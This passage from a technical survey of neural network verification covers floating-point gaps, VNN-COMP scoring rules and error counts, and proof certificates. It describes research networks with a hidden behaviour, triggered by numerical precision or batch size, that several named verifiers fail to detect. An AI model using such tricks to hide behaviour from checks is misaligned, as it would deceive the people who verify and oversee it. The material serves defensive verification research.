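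### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, and the result can depend on the precision and on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic,

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0,

because the 1 is too small to change the first number. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1 in both cases.

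In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already used rounding errors to find inputs that showed two verifiers were unsound. Szász and colleagues built neurons that compute sums like the one above. They connected these neurons to a digit classifier so that it worked normally when the sum gave one result but changed its predictions when the sum gave the other.

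The classifier was 98.11% accurate in normal conditions, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active. One version switched between normal and hidden behaviour on the same GPU, depending on whether it processed images one at a time or in batches of ten.

The group ran eight verifiers on these networks, including MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly. All eight missed the change triggered by precision. All eight handled the easiest network based on the order of operations, but only four, from the DeepPoly and DeepZ family, handled a harder one, and none handled the hardest. The hardest network is weaker evidence of practical danger because its hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the group tried.

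These attacks are deliberate and rely on enormous weights or constants, so they do not show how often ordinary networks go wrong. They matter most when whoever supplies the network has a reason to deceive the verifier. Exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still be checking the idealised network. Szász and colleagues argue that bound propagation can cover the deployed network if the deployment always uses the same order of operations and the verifier exactly matches that order and the deployment's precision and rounding.

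Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why this matters. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), should never decrease as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for 15.0000029.

General software verifiers can analyze such details but perform poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect ones on 3%, so roughly one in five definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving the tools code for mathematical functions they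 did not fully support made little difference.

### How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples

Rounding also affects how the competition judges results, so the organisers scored the 2025 results both with and without a small tolerance. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice affected only fifth and sixth place. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV and nnenum swapped those two places.

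A tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. The earlier property y < 2.00001, with x₁ limited to [−1, 1], is true. The input x₁ = 1.00005, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2.0001, which exceeds the bound, but it lies slightly outside the region. If the referee accepts this input within the tolerance, the false counterexample earns points, and so does a correct proof.

The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. There are three possible outcomes:

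- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points.
- If the output falls short by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but it does not count against a proof.
- Otherwise the result is incorrect.

Under these rules, x₁ = 1.00005 fails. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 still earns full points, even though the property is true, because y = 2 is within 0.0001 of the threshold. The stricter check prevents penalties for correct proofs, but contradictory answers can still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference run rounds its results, so a borderline counterexample could get a different verdict with other software.

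### What the 2026 error counts reveal

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result in the category "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The counts cover the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported results | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
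| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the check. Agate's developer blames the late counterexample bug, which is unrelated to how the tool bounds a network. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the 94 results for NeuralSAT or the 58 for nnenum, so we can't tell whether a borrowed technique caused them. NeuralSAT's code had apparently not changed since 2025, so the stricter check or the new benchmarks may have exposed existing problems in the tool.

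The penalty also depends on how a tool's errors are spread across benchmarks. A tool cannot score below zero on any benchmark, so many errors on one benchmark may lower its overall score less than a few errors on each of several. NeuralSAT came fourth despite its errors, which suggests that they were concentrated on a few benchmarks.

A low count of incorrect results does not prove that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if the sampled range appears safe. Its developer calls these proofs unsound. SobolBox reported 204 of them, but the competition counted only two incorrect results of any kind. The competition catches a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

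This makes ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformer benchmark hard to judge. Marabou's unsound proofs on the same benchmark went unchallenged in 2023, and the benchmark's proposers removed instances for which an attack had found a counterexample. ACT compares its bounds with the network's outputs on sample inputs, which can catch some bugs, but the samples may miss an input that would reveal a wrong bound. There is no direct evidence that the proofs are wrong, but the competition results cannot confirm that they are right.

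### Proof certificates

A verifier can remove much of the doubt about its answers by producing a certificate, which is a record of its proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A counterexample serves as its own certificate, but a proof needs a certificate for every part of the search.

For a piece that contains no inputs, the certificate can be a list of multipliers, like those that reveal contradictions in β-CROWN. Regardless of how the solver found them, the checker only has to confirm that none is negative and that the multiplied constraints add up to something impossible, such as 1 ≤ 0. It uses exact fractions to avoid rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for this check grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

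The main difficulty is the number of pieces that splitting creates. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Marabou that records its proof as a tree. The tree grows with every split and can become exponentially large in the number of neurons, so even small networks may require a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shows how to shrink the proof by removing facts that Marabou derived during the search but did not need for the final proof. The same analysis could help find shorter conflict clauses, so producing proofs might eventually make the search faster too.

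Like Marabou, NeuralSAT has a published method for generating and checking proofs. The competition does not require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues list them as a long-term goal.

Tuned slopes and split multipliers should be among the easier borrowed techniques to certify, because any valid values give a sound bound. A checker could recompute the bound once from the final values, without repeating the gradient steps. But it would also have to check the intermediate bounds, and a fast GPU search can produce a huge number of pieces to check, as it did for the simulated drone controller.

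Cutting planes from a commercial solver are harder to certify because GCP-CROWN receives the inequality without a derivation, so the checker would need separate evidence that the cut removes no real solution. Cuts that BICCOS infers from its own search are easier to certify, since the certificate can refer to the proof of the piece that produced them. For Marabou, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* leaves to future work both checking the proofs of tightened bounds and supporting abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes DeepPoly. Marabou's borrowed bound propagation therefore still needs this work.

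A certificate would have exposed the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA if the checker did not use the same library. It would also have exposed the bug in the verifier that returned only its last result, because the proofs for the other labels would be missing. Certificates would not catch a mismatch between the idealised network and the deployed one.

Checking a result also doesn't help if the verifier and the checker both misread the property. Until 2026, each team wrote its own program to read the competition's property files, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version of the file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages.
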